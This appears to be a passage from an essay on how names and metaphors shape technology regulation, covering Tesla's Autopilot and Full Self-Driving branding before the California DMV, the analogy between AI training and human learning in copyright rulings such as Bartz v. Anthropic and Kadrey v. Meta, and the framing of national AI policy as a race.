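The insurers' institute tested Hart's worry, which was a guess about what people would infer. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random, so about 800 people judged each name. The interviewers gave only the name, without the make of car or any description.

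Of the people who heard the name "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using the system. The figure was 33 percent or lower for each of the other names: BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, and Traffic Jam Assist (used by both Audi and Acura). "Autopilot" also had the highest share of people who thought each of the other activities in the survey was safe, including reading a book and texting. Six percent thought a nap would be all right with Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the other systems.

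Respondents were assigned names at random, so the differences must come from the names and from whatever people already associated with them. Those associations are a weakness of the survey. Tesla was already famous in 2018, and so was Autopilot, both for the promises of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and for its crashes. Some respondents must have known whose system it was and may have been giving their opinion of Tesla, while few people can have had any opinion of Traffic Jam Assist. The name of Nissan's system, ProPILOT Assist, also borrows from flying, yet drivers responded to it much as they did to the names other than Autopilot. The word "Assist" may have cancelled the effect of "Pilot", or the flying metaphor may have mattered less than Tesla's reputation, but the survey cannot show which.

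Whether the effect came from the name "Autopilot" or from Tesla's reputation may not matter much to a regulator, since customers encounter the two together and Tesla was responsible for both. The distinction matters more to the argument about metaphor, because the same name might have had a smaller effect coming from an unknown company.

Drivers misjudged the other names too. Of the five systems, only Super Cruise was designed for hands-off driving, since it checks attention with a camera pointed at the driver's face. No more than a third of people who heard its name thought hands-off driving was safe, well below the share for Autopilot, whose manual required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Few respondents had used such a system, and all answered a hypothetical question without seeing a manual or warning. Teoh concluded that the names influence how drivers think they can use these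 systems and that "Autopilot" had the strongest effect, but acknowledged that a name alone cannot teach anyone to use a system properly.

### One car under two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) reports an experiment that used invented names to avoid the problem of Tesla's fame. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity connected with American motoring clubs, sponsored the work. Singer and Jenness recruited 90 people around Washington, DC, who had never driven a Level 2 car. All drove the same Cadillac, with its logos covered, for about 31 miles on a motorway using Super Cruise. Half knew the system as "DriveAssist" and half as "AutonoDrive".

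Before the drive, each person learned about the system from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road. The DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials stressed its capabilities and the effort it saved. The DriveAssist guide had a photograph of a driver with their hands in their lap, near the wheel, and the AutonoDrive guide showed the driver smiling, with their hands behind their head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video was energetic until the section on limitations, which he read quickly and in a flat voice. The researcher who gave the AutonoDrive demonstrations personally vouched for the system's reliability.

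The experiment therefore tested a whole style of marketing and can't show how much of the result is due to the name. To isolate the name's effect, the researchers would have had to change only the name in the guide. But the design suits the selection claim, because the two versions differed in emphasis while containing the same important safety information and nothing false.

After the training, 88 of the 90 participants correctly answered that drivers could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to act at all times. But the two groups differed on what the car could do. The questionnaire described eight possible collisions, including one with a deer walking towards the lane, and asked whether the system would avoid them without help. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that it would in all eight cases, though Super Cruise is not designed to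 avoid collisions. The same group was also more confident in the system in seven of 18 situations that tested ordinary control of the car, where chance alone would produce about one such difference. More of its members wrongly believed that the system responded to vehicles beside and behind them. They were also more willing to eat, hold a phone conversation and drive faster than usual while using it.

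Driving the car for half an hour did not correct these beliefs. Many of the differences between the two groups persisted, although the researchers had expected the groups to converge. Where people in either group changed their minds significantly, they became more confident.

Singer and Jenness also measured how people reacted when the system stopped working. Near the end of the outward journey, Super Cruise reached the edge of its mapped area and handed back control without notice, flashing a red light and beeping. They had predicted slower reactions from the AutonoDrive group, but their summary instead contrasts training methods. People who had watched a live demonstration were the least likely to respond promptly and kept their hands off the wheel longest. The main conclusions about branding concern what people believed and what they said they would be willing to do, so they don't establish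 that a confident name makes people drive worse.

### California's case against the names

The California DMV began investigating Tesla's advertising in May 2021. Its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) dates the formal accusations to November 2023, although the agency had filed an earlier complaint in July 2022. The DMV objected to both names and to a sentence on Tesla's website, which described a system designed for short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", though no Tesla on sale could drive that way. California's legislature had meanwhile passed a law against deceiving buyers about how much of the driving a car can do itself.

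Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had never objected, which the company took as implicit approval. It also claimed that the state's advertising rules violated its constitutional right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). In June 2024 Tesla asked for the case to be dismissed. Its lawyers argued that full self-driving "capability" meant something the cars would be able to do after future software updates (Claims Journal, 2024). Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge, refused to dismiss the case before the DMV had presented its evidence.

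Cox held the hearing on 21–25 July 2025 and sent the DMV a proposed decision on 20 November, which became public on 16 December when the DMV adopted its findings. She called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", as quoted by Electrek. She rejected the argument about the future because Tesla had written its claims in the present tense. She found that "Autopilot" was not unambiguously false, but thought a reasonable person could take it to mean that the car did not need the driver's constant, undivided attention. She placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition" of companies that mislead customers with ambiguous words while keeping a harmless meaning to fall back on.

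Her finding on "Full Self-Driving" upholds the simplest form of the accuracy claim. On "Autopilot", she accepts that the comparison with aircraft could be correct but still holds Tesla responsible for the other meaning, which buyers were likely to take from the name.

Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars in California for 30 days each. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. The DMV may have been lenient partly because Tesla's factory in Fremont employs about 20,000 people. Cox had also considered making Tesla repay customers, but decided against it because the case had not established any loss she could quantify.

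Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the 2023 accusations. In January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. The DMV closed the matter on 17 February, announcing that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

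The order of events suggests that the threat worked, but Tesla also had a commercial reason for the change. At about the same time, it stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a one-off $8,000 and began offering it only by subscription, at $99 a month. Keeping a cheaper product on sale would have given customers less reason to subscribe.

### Tesla's suit and the question of proof

On 13 February, four days before the DMV closed the case, Tesla sued to overturn the finding. In its complaint, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, Tesla said the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. No court had reported a ruling by early December 2026, so the finding stands for now.

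Tesla's main argument is that the DMV never proved that any customers in California were confused. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla says it repeatedly tells people in its marketing and manuals that the systems are not autonomous, and that nobody can buy or use them without seeing these warnings. This argument deserves more respect than it has generally received. Teoh's respondents heard a name over the telephone, whereas Tesla's customers also had a contract, a manual and a car that warned them when they let go of the wheel. The AAA experiment also supports Tesla on one point, since almost everyone who had received proper instructions knew they had to keep watching the road, even when the system was called "AutonoDrive".

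Under advertising law, a regulator usually has to show only that a reasonable person would probably be misled, not that any customer was. Cox applied this test to "Autopilot". She also had some evidence about real people. The DMV had submitted complaints from users, as WardsAuto reported at the time of the hearing, and both sides had argued over surveys. Electrek, whose commentary is openly hostile to Tesla, writes that the poll by Tesla's own expert found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names.

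But the AAA experiment separates two ways of being "confused." People may be wrong about their duty to watch the road, or they may know their duty and be wrong about what the car will do if they neglect it. Tesla's warnings address the first mistake, but the AutonoDrive group mostly made the second. That mistake is still dangerous, because a driver who expects the car to brake for a deer has less reason to obey the rule to watch for one.

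Tesla also argued, according to Electrek, that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally. People don't take many computing terms literally, such as "desktop", but that argument is harder to make about a feature for which customers had paid between $8,000 and $15,000. Tesla had a stronger complaint about delay, because the DMV let the names stand for years while the company built a business on them and owners may have learned what the systems could do. The delay is a reason for a mild penalty, which the DMV imposed, but it doesn't help first-time Tesla buyers, who haven't had those years to learn.

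Proof has been a greater obstacle for customers suing on their own behalf. In a separate case, Tesla owners in California are suing over a statement on the company's website that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. The judges did not decide whether the statement was false, and Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the owners have asked the full court to reconsider. A product's name would presumably raise fewer questions about what each buyer had seen, since every buyer sees the name when ordering.

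### What new wording could not change

Once the DMV treated the case as an advertising dispute, the main question was what a buyer would understand, and the obvious remedy was different wording. Steve Gordon, the DMV's director, said Tesla could resolve it with "simple steps". None of those steps required Tesla to change how the software drove, where drivers could switch it on, or how the car checked that they were paying attention.

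These features differ considerably between Level 2 systems. Around 2020, Autopilot measured attention by whether the driver moved the wheel from time to time. Super Cruise tracked the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looked away for several seconds, it flashed a light, then sounded an alarm and gave up control, then gave a spoken warning, and finally stopped the car and called the emergency services. It also worked only on divided motorways that Cadillac had mapped. Such measures protect people who misunderstood the name and people who understood it but got bored. In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the side of a lorry's trailer in Florida, killing its driver. The car had not detected his hands on the wheel. A more modest name might have led him to keep them there, but a stricter system might have slowed the car when he took them off.

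Other authorities did take up these matters. In December 2023, a month after the DMV's accusations, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's alerts, following an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In August 2025, a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash with Autopilot engaged, and the company faces a judgment of $243 million. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2.88 million Teslas after linking Full Self-Driving to 58 incidents, some of which involved cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes.

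The division of legal powers, rather than the word, kept design off the agenda in California. American law leaves vehicle safety standards to the federal government, while states license dealers and police their advertising, so the DMV acted on the names because those were within its power. The names also did not determine which rules the cars had to meet. California requires special permits for autonomous vehicles, which it defines as Level 3 and above, and Tesla told the DMV that its systems were Level 2. The company could thus sell a car as self-driving and have the state regulate it as an ordinary one. Because the legal category depended on a technical scale, and not on a contested word as in the EU's AI Act, the name could differ from the category until the DMV objected.

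European regulators consider the name and the design together, because a carmaker needs official approval before it can sell such a system. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reported in October that Tesla was giving up the Full Self-Driving name there to help secure approval. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe* (Moon, 2026) gives the new name as "Assisted Driving". This is very close to "DriveAssist", the cautious name in the AAA experiment, and the results for that group give reason not to expect too much of it. Before driving, 27 percent of the DriveAssist group wrongly believed that the car would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high, and after half an hour at the wheel, 62 percent believed it.

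## Machine "learning": an analogy with human readers in copyright cases

In copyright suits against AI developers, judges have had to decide how far to accept the developers' claim that their models "learn" from books. People may learn from a book without paying its author for what they learn. If training a model is learning in that sense, a company that copies millions of books to train one seems to owe their authors nothing. Maas describes litigation over new technology as a battle of analogies, and in June 2025 two judges of the same federal court in California took opposite sides on this analogy within two days of each other.

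### What training does to a book

*Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup's ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic used books to train its Claude models. Anthropic copied each book it selected from its digital library into a training set, then made a cleaned copy without page numbers and repeated headings. Software split the text into tokens, which are short sequences of characters, and replaced each with a number. The word "unthinkable" might become three tokens, for "un", "think" and "able". During training, Anthropic copied the tokenized text so many times that it said even estimating the number would be impractical.

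During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. Suppose a book contains the sentence "She closed the door and turned off the light." The software gives the model everything up to the last word, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "light" gets 20 percent, the software adjusts the model's weights slightly so that "light" would get a little more next time. It repeats this across trillions of words. Rehak would call the result a configured program, though nearly everyone else says that the model has learned.

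The finished model consists of weights and contains no book files. Most sentences in the training data change the weights only a little, and their effects blend with those of countless others. But some passages, especially ones that occur many times in the data, affect the weights enough that a user can extract them almost word for word. Engineers call this memorisation. The computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that one of Meta's Llama models had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, although the models they tested had memorised little of most books. People who say that a model learns from books and people who say that it stores them can therefore both be partly right, and how far each is right depends on the book and the model.

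### Fair use

In the United States, someone who copies a protected work without permission can defend the copying as "fair use". The Copyright Act tells judges to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the defendant used;
4. the effect on the work's potential market or value.

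On the first factor, judges mainly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it adds something new with a further purpose or a different character. A parody of a song usually qualifies, unlike a bootleg recording. In both of the June 2025 cases, the second factor favoured the authors but carried little weight, and the third favoured the developers because models train better on whole books. The disagreement was over the first and fourth factors, and each judge considered a comparison with human learners under both.

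### The reader who wants to write

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and had later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

The authors themselves argued that training the model on their books was like using the books to train a person to read and write, and that they should therefore be able to stop Anthropic from training on them. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that authors cannot stop people from learning from their books, and that while people may have to pay to get a text, it "would be unthinkable" to charge them each time they read it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He likened Anthropic's models to a "reader aspiring to be a writer" and held that training was transformative.

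The step from reading to training is doubtful. People owe nothing for reading because American copyright law gives authors control over copying, and reading makes no copy. Training requires a great deal of copying, which the comparison leaves out. Alsup's own order mentions a closer human parallel. In the 1990s, courts held that the oil company Texaco had infringed copyright when its employees kept copies of scientific articles in their personal desk libraries. The company had to pay even though its employees were learning from the articles.

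Alsup could reply that fair use exists to excuse copying, so Anthropic's copying cannot settle the question, and that he used the comparison only to identify the purpose of the copying. But the authors had also argued that computers should not be allowed to do whatever people do. Alsup answered by distinguishing the decision they cited, a Delaware ruling against the legal search company Ross Intelligence, whose system found existing text and wrote nothing new. This addressed the precedent but did not explain why a freedom people have as readers should extend to a company's software.

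The comparison also has an unfavorable implication for Anthropic, because a human reader has to buy or borrow a book first. Alsup held that the pirated library was a separate use from training and was not fair, and he ordered a trial over it. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026. Mills calls the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material, but Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, and the claim that survived his order concerned how Anthropic got the books.

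### The schoolchildren

Under the fourth factor, the authors argued that trained models would produce an explosion of works that compete with theirs. Alsup assumed this was true, but said their complaint was no different from complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" would do the same. He held that copyright does not protect authors against that kind of competition, so this factor also favoured Anthropic.

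The comparison matters more here than under the first factor, because Alsup used it to dismiss a harm he had accepted as real. But it doesn't account for scale. A class of thirty children may produce one or two novelists decades later, who each write a book every few years. One person with a language model can produce more books than that in a week, and millions of people have access to such a model.

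### "This inapt analogy"

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta* on 25 June, two days after Alsup. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before it gave up and downloaded the books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer copyrighted works for free.

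In the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Chhabria wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He called Alsup's comparison an "inapt analogy" and no basis for "blowing off" the most important of the four fair use factors. He reasoned that copyright exists to preserve people's incentive to create, and that a flood of machine-written romances or gardening books could destroy that incentive even if none of them copied a line, a harm he called market dilution.

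The comparison also came up under the first factor, again from the authors' side. Law professors who supported the authors argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so Meta was using the books for their ordinary purpose and had transformed nothing. Chhabria rejected this for two reasons. First, a model removes a word, predicts it, and updates itself according to whether it was right, billions or trillions of times, and "this is not how a human reads a book." Second, Meta had made a tool that anyone can use, which might multiply creative expression far more than teaching individual people does.

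Scale therefore helped Meta under the first factor and hurt it under the fourth. Both effects are possible because a tool that helps millions of people write can benefit the public and still ruin some of the authors whose books it was trained on. The comparison with a pupil is a poor guide under either factor because it leaves out scale, the feature of the technology that matters most to both sides.

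Chhabria used the learning metaphor himself, writing that language models "learn to understand language" and that books are good for training their "memory". But after looking at how training works, he rejected the everyday inference that worried Rehak.

Meta still won. The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint, and Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on their sales after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria listed what the authors would have needed to show: that Llama could write such books, that those books competed with theirs, how many sales they lost, and how much of the harm came from training on copyrighted books rather than on older ones that anyone may copy. He decided only that these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments" and had not gathered evidence for the right one.

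| Question | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Is training transformative? | Yes, "spectacularly so" | Yes, "highly" |
| Is it like human reading? | Yes, so authors cannot charge for it | No; the mechanism and the scale both differ |
| Does a flood of competing, non-infringing works count as harm? | No, even if it happens | Yes, and it may often decide the case |
| Do lost licence fees for training count? | No | No |
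| What about the pirated copies? | A separate use, and not fair | Part of training, and judged with it |
| Who won on training? | Anthropic | Meta |

### What the analogy changed

The two rulings come close to a comparison of similar cases decided with and without the analogy, which the argument about metaphor usually lacks. Alsup and Chhabria sat in the same court and applied the same statute to similar technology in the same week, but Alsup accepted the analogy and Chhabria rejected it. Both found the training transformative and ruled for the developer. Alsup very probably did not need the analogy to an aspiring writer to decide the first factor, since Chhabria reached the same answer without it.

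The difference matters to the next author who sues. Suppose a writer of spy novels can prove that machine-written thrillers have taken half her sales, though none of them copies her text. Her evidence would be irrelevant under Alsup's reasoning, because he assumed such harm and held that it does not count. Under Chhabria's, she would probably win. The analogy thus helps to exclude one particular harm from consideration, the harm caused by competing works that do not infringe copyright.

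Besides the analogy to schoolchildren, Alsup cited *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 decision in which an appeals court protected a company that had copied game code to make compatible games, even though those games then competed with Sega's. Chhabria replied that the company had needed only the functional parts of the code, whereas Meta's models benefit from an author's choice and order of words. Without the analogy, Alsup might well have relied on *Sega* and reached the same result. But he would then have had to explain why a case about a few competing games should govern millions of competing books, a question the analogy made easy to miss.

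Neither opinion binds any other judge, but later judges can borrow the arguments in both. Because Anthropic settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's analogy in that case.

The history of this analogy shows that a metaphor can work against the people who use it. The authors in *Bartz*, and the professors who backed the authors in *Kadrey*, introduced the comparison with human learning because they thought it would help authors. It could have, since publishers sell textbooks to people who want to learn from them, and a company that uses books for learning might be expected to pay like any other customer. Alsup instead used the comparison to extend the freedom of readers to AI training, and the authors lost on that issue, much as Lovelock lost control of "Gaia".

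### A model as a store of copies

In November 2025, courts in Britain and Germany considered a rival description, in which a model is a place where copies are kept.

In the British case, which came first, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over its image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any had taken place in Britain. That left its argument that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. On 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy. But she held that it must contain, or have once contained, a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. She described them as the product of patterns and features learnt in training. Getty won only a narrow point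 about trade marks, because some generated images had reproduced its watermarks.

A week later, the Munich Regional Court decided a case that GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in answer to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models did not store particular texts but reflected what they had learned from the training data as a whole. The judges found that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, because users could reliably get them out, and that it made no difference that they existed there as numerical values. European law allows "text and data mining", in which software copies works to analyse them. The judges held that this exception covers copies made to extract information, but not lasting copies of the lyrics inside the model.

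Differences in the facts explain much of the apparent contradiction between the rulings. The German judges had evidence that the model could reproduce the lyrics. Getty did not claim to have found its photographs in the model's weights, and argued that it did not need to. Lawyers can test whether a model stores a particular work by trying to make the model reproduce it, and both courts could decide whether the works were stored without deciding whether software resembles a student.

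How much the answer matters depends on the law. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books in "compressed" form and could have reproduced them. He still found fair use, because filters kept the text from reaching users and American law let him consider the purpose of the copying. The Munich judges had no such open-ended defence to apply, so once they found a copy that the mining exception did not cover, they held that OpenAI had infringed. Chhabria had little evidence of storage to consider, since neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 tokens from any of the plaintiffs' books.

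Both European rulings came from courts of first instance. The British judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and the German decision was also open to appeal.

### The argument over the comparison

The comparison with learning appeals to people who think copyright already reaches too far. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* welcomed the *Bartz* ruling, arguing that training is equivalent to how people learn from past works. The law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey had proposed a legal principle of "fair learning" in 2021. They argued that developers should generally be free to copy works if they do so only to get at the parts copyright does not protect, such as facts, ideas and the way a language works.

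Rights holders find the comparison false and convenient. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argues that Alsup barely explained why training is transformative, beyond saying that it generates new text and comparing it to an aspiring writer. It calls his assumption about human reading and learning one of the most remarkable flaws in his analysis. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*, an official digest of the ruling, nevertheless includes the comparison in its summary of the court's reasoning.

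The Copyright Office had rejected the comparison in May 2025, a month before the ruling. In a report on AI training, it said that a student may not copy every book in a library to get an education. It also said that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas developers make perfect copies that software can analyse almost instantly. The argument about the student is stronger because it holds even if training a model is like human learning.

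Matthew Sag, a law professor who supports fair use for training, relies on a different argument, which he calls "non-expressive use" in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*. Courts have repeatedly allowed companies to copy whole works as an intermediate step, for example to build a search engine or detect plagiarism, as long as the product does not ordinarily pass the authors' expression on to the public. This argument nearly reverses the comparison with human readers. People read a novel for its expression, whereas a plagiarism detector may copy the novel because nobody reads that copy for its expression. James Grimmelmann noted this oddity in 2016, when he wrote that copyright had come to treat reading by machines as if it did not count, while still regulating copying by people.

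A developer who uses both arguments is therefore claiming that its model is like a reader and also that it is nothing like one. The second claim describes how models work more accurately, but it also has a weakness, which Chhabria identified. Authors express themselves through word choice, word order and syntax, so a model that extracts statistics about these is still using expression.

Cooper and Grimmelmann examined the metaphors themselves in a 2024 essay. They argued that lawyers, judges and scholars misunderstood one another because they meant different things by "memorization". They proposed saying that a model has memorised a text when someone can reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. They concluded that such a model contains a copy in the legal sense. They also rejected a comparison with the video recorder, which copies whatever its owner chooses,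 because a model comes with particular works already in it. Like McDermott's advice on the program called UNDERSTAND, their proposal replaces an argument over a human word with something a person can check. Words taken from human life do not necessarily favour the developers, since "memorisation" comes from human life just as "learning" does, yet it helps the copyright holders.

Critics of Chhabria could say that he replaced one metaphor with others. "Flood" and "dilution" draw attention to the volume of new books and away from readers who might like some of them. *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now*, a response from the pro-fair-use group Authors Alliance, offers opposing comparisons, noting that professional chess grew more popular after a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and that public libraries also cost publishers sales. The group makes a stronger legal argument that no earlier court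 had let speculative disruption of a market defeat a transformative use, and that almost any new technology could fail such a test. It also doubts that an author could ever separate the effect of one company's model from everything else that affects sales.

These descriptions lead to different views about payment. Someone who regards training as reading will think a licence fee absurd, since nobody needs a licence to read, while someone who regards it as copying will find a fee normal and argue only about the amount. Chhabria thought that companies expecting to earn billions would find a way to pay. Sag replies that existing deals cover a tiny fraction of the data that leading models need, and that licensing cannot extend to billions of separate rights. Calling the process learning or copying does not help to resolve this dispute, which is about costs.

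### The courts in late 2026

On 1 September 2026, the US Department of Justice intervened in a large group of copyright cases against OpenAI before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. Its statement quotes Alsup's phrase "transformative—spectacularly so". But in the passage that Sag reproduces, the department contrasts models with readers instead of likening them. It says that OpenAI copies works so that a model can learn statistical patterns in text, whereas authors write to entertain or educate "a reading audience". *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) notes that the department also calls market dilution "deeply flawed". The department argues that courts should judge a model's outputs separately from its training, and that copyright does not recognise harm to an author from a work that merely shares a genre with the author's book. It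 thus reached Alsup's result on the fourth factor by ordinary legal argument, which is further evidence that his comparison with schoolchildren was unnecessary.

The department was open about its interests, arguing that restricting fair use would damage national security and the American AI industry, and that only the largest companies could afford licence fees. Stein is free to disregard the statement.

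Four weeks later, Ross Intelligence, the developer in the Delaware ruling that Alsup had distinguished, lost on appeal. Ross had built a search engine for lawyers and trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo had a legal question and several passages from court opinions that ranged from "great" to "irrelevant" as answers. Many of the questions closely followed headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its service Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the Third Circuit appeals court that the headnotes were protected and that Ross's use was not fair.

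Her opinion is good evidence about the word "learning" because she uses it freely and it still did not help Ross. She writes that Ross's program "had to learn" what makes a passage responsive, and in a footnote she defines machine learning as analysing data "to learn how to perform a task". But she writes that the case only appeared to concern the future of legal technology and was really "an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used a rival's material for a very similar purpose and hoped to take its customers. How the software acquired its abilities hardly mattered once she had described the dispute as one between two competing businesses.

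The ruling does not settle the dispute between Alsup and Chhabria. Ross's system returned existing passages and wrote nothing, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Copyright lawyers still expect parties to test its reasoning in the pending generative AI cases. Madigan (2026) takes the rights holders' view in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. In early November, Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that American courts had still not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work.

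The comparison of a model to an aspiring writer seems to be losing influence as a legal argument, even though developers have kept much of what Alsup gave them. Their most powerful ally, the Justice Department, now prefers to describe training as the extraction of statistical patterns. The description of a model as a store of copies has gained support in Germany, where GEMA could produce the lyrics, but failed in Britain, where Getty could not show any stored photographs. Stein's cases were heading towards summary judgment in September, and he will have to choose among these descriptions or, like Montgomery-Reeves, decide mainly on the basis of who competes with whom.

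## The AI "race": national strategies and the option of slowing down

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its national AI policy under the title "Winning the Race". *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and calls on the country to win as it won the space race. In the White House (2025) announcement, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable". The US Justice Department applied the same view of AI a year later when it warned that stricter copyright rules would damage national security. Critics of the race metaphor complain that it discourages negotiation.

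### What a race implies

Runners in a race follow one track to a finish line, one of them wins, and anyone who slows down falls behind. When people describe AI as a race, each of these features favours some policies and makes others awkward to propose.

| What a race implies | What it favours in AI policy | What it makes harder to propose |
|---|---|---|
| One track | Building the same kind of large models as the leaders, only sooner | Paying for a different kind of AI, or refusing some uses |
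| A finish line | Emergency spending and exemptions from ordinary rules | Permanent institutions for a technology people will go on using |
| One winner | Secrecy, export controls, support for the strongest national firms | Joint research, mutual inspection, treaties |
| Delay is loss | Fewer permits and tests before a company builds or releases something | Waiting periods, pauses, long public consultation |

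In 1961, President Kennedy gave the space race a finish line, a Moon landing before the end of the decade. Once astronauts had landed, the government lost interest and NASA cancelled the last three planned missions. Nobody has named an equivalent goal for AI. The administration speaks of dominance, which a country has to keep defending, so even the country in the lead would apparently have to keep competing.

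The same history gives less support to the idea that delay means defeat. In January 1967 a fire on the launch pad killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA flew no crews for about twenty months while engineers redesigned the capsule, but it still landed people on the Moon first. Kennedy had suggested to the United Nations in 1963 that the Americans and the Soviets go there together.

### Arms races and ordinary competition

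People also use "race" for both running races and arms races, which work differently. Runners have nothing to gain by all agreeing to slow down. In an arms race, states build weapons because their rivals are building them. There is no finish line, and both sides can end up poorer and no safer, so both may gain by slowing down if each can check what the other is doing. Someone who calls AI development an arms race can therefore point to a precedent for mutual restraint, the 1972 agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles and missile defences. But the term implies that AI is a weapon, when most of it is commercial software.

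In economic competition, several firms can prosper at once, and a firm that falls behind usually loses money rather than its independence. Governments generally want such competition to continue. Competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so AI companies that wanted to slow down together might need the government's help to do so legally.

AI development involves all of these contests, and people easily confuse one with another. A country whose companies sell fewer chatbots loses some export income, which is different from losing a war.

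### Plans from Washington, Beijing and Brussels

*White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the American plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The administration proposed removing federal rules that hinder AI, speeding up permits for data centres, and considering a state's AI laws when awarding federal money. It also wanted to sell American systems to allies and tighten controls on chip exports to rivals. In his preface, President Trump justified the urgency by saying that competitors "race to exploit these technologies" (quoted in Carvao, 2025).

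These policies match the table closely. But the administration also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, tests of advanced models for national-security risks, and investment in biosecurity. Safety was therefore on the agenda alongside talk of a race, though no measure in the plan would have made a developer wait.

Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a plan in very different language. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI "an international public good" whose potential people can realise only through "global solidarity". Although nobody can win a public good, a country that supplies others with models and computing power gains influence over them. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) reads the plan as a sign of China's ambition to shape global rules "amid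 intensifying technological competition". The Chinese government had used more competitive language in 2017, when it set out to gain a first-mover advantage and lead the world in AI innovation by 2030.

European officials who describe AI as a race have to account for Europe being behind. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris that the AI race was far from over. The Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* followed in April, with plans for up to five very large computing centres. That November the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which would slow down regulation rather than AI development.

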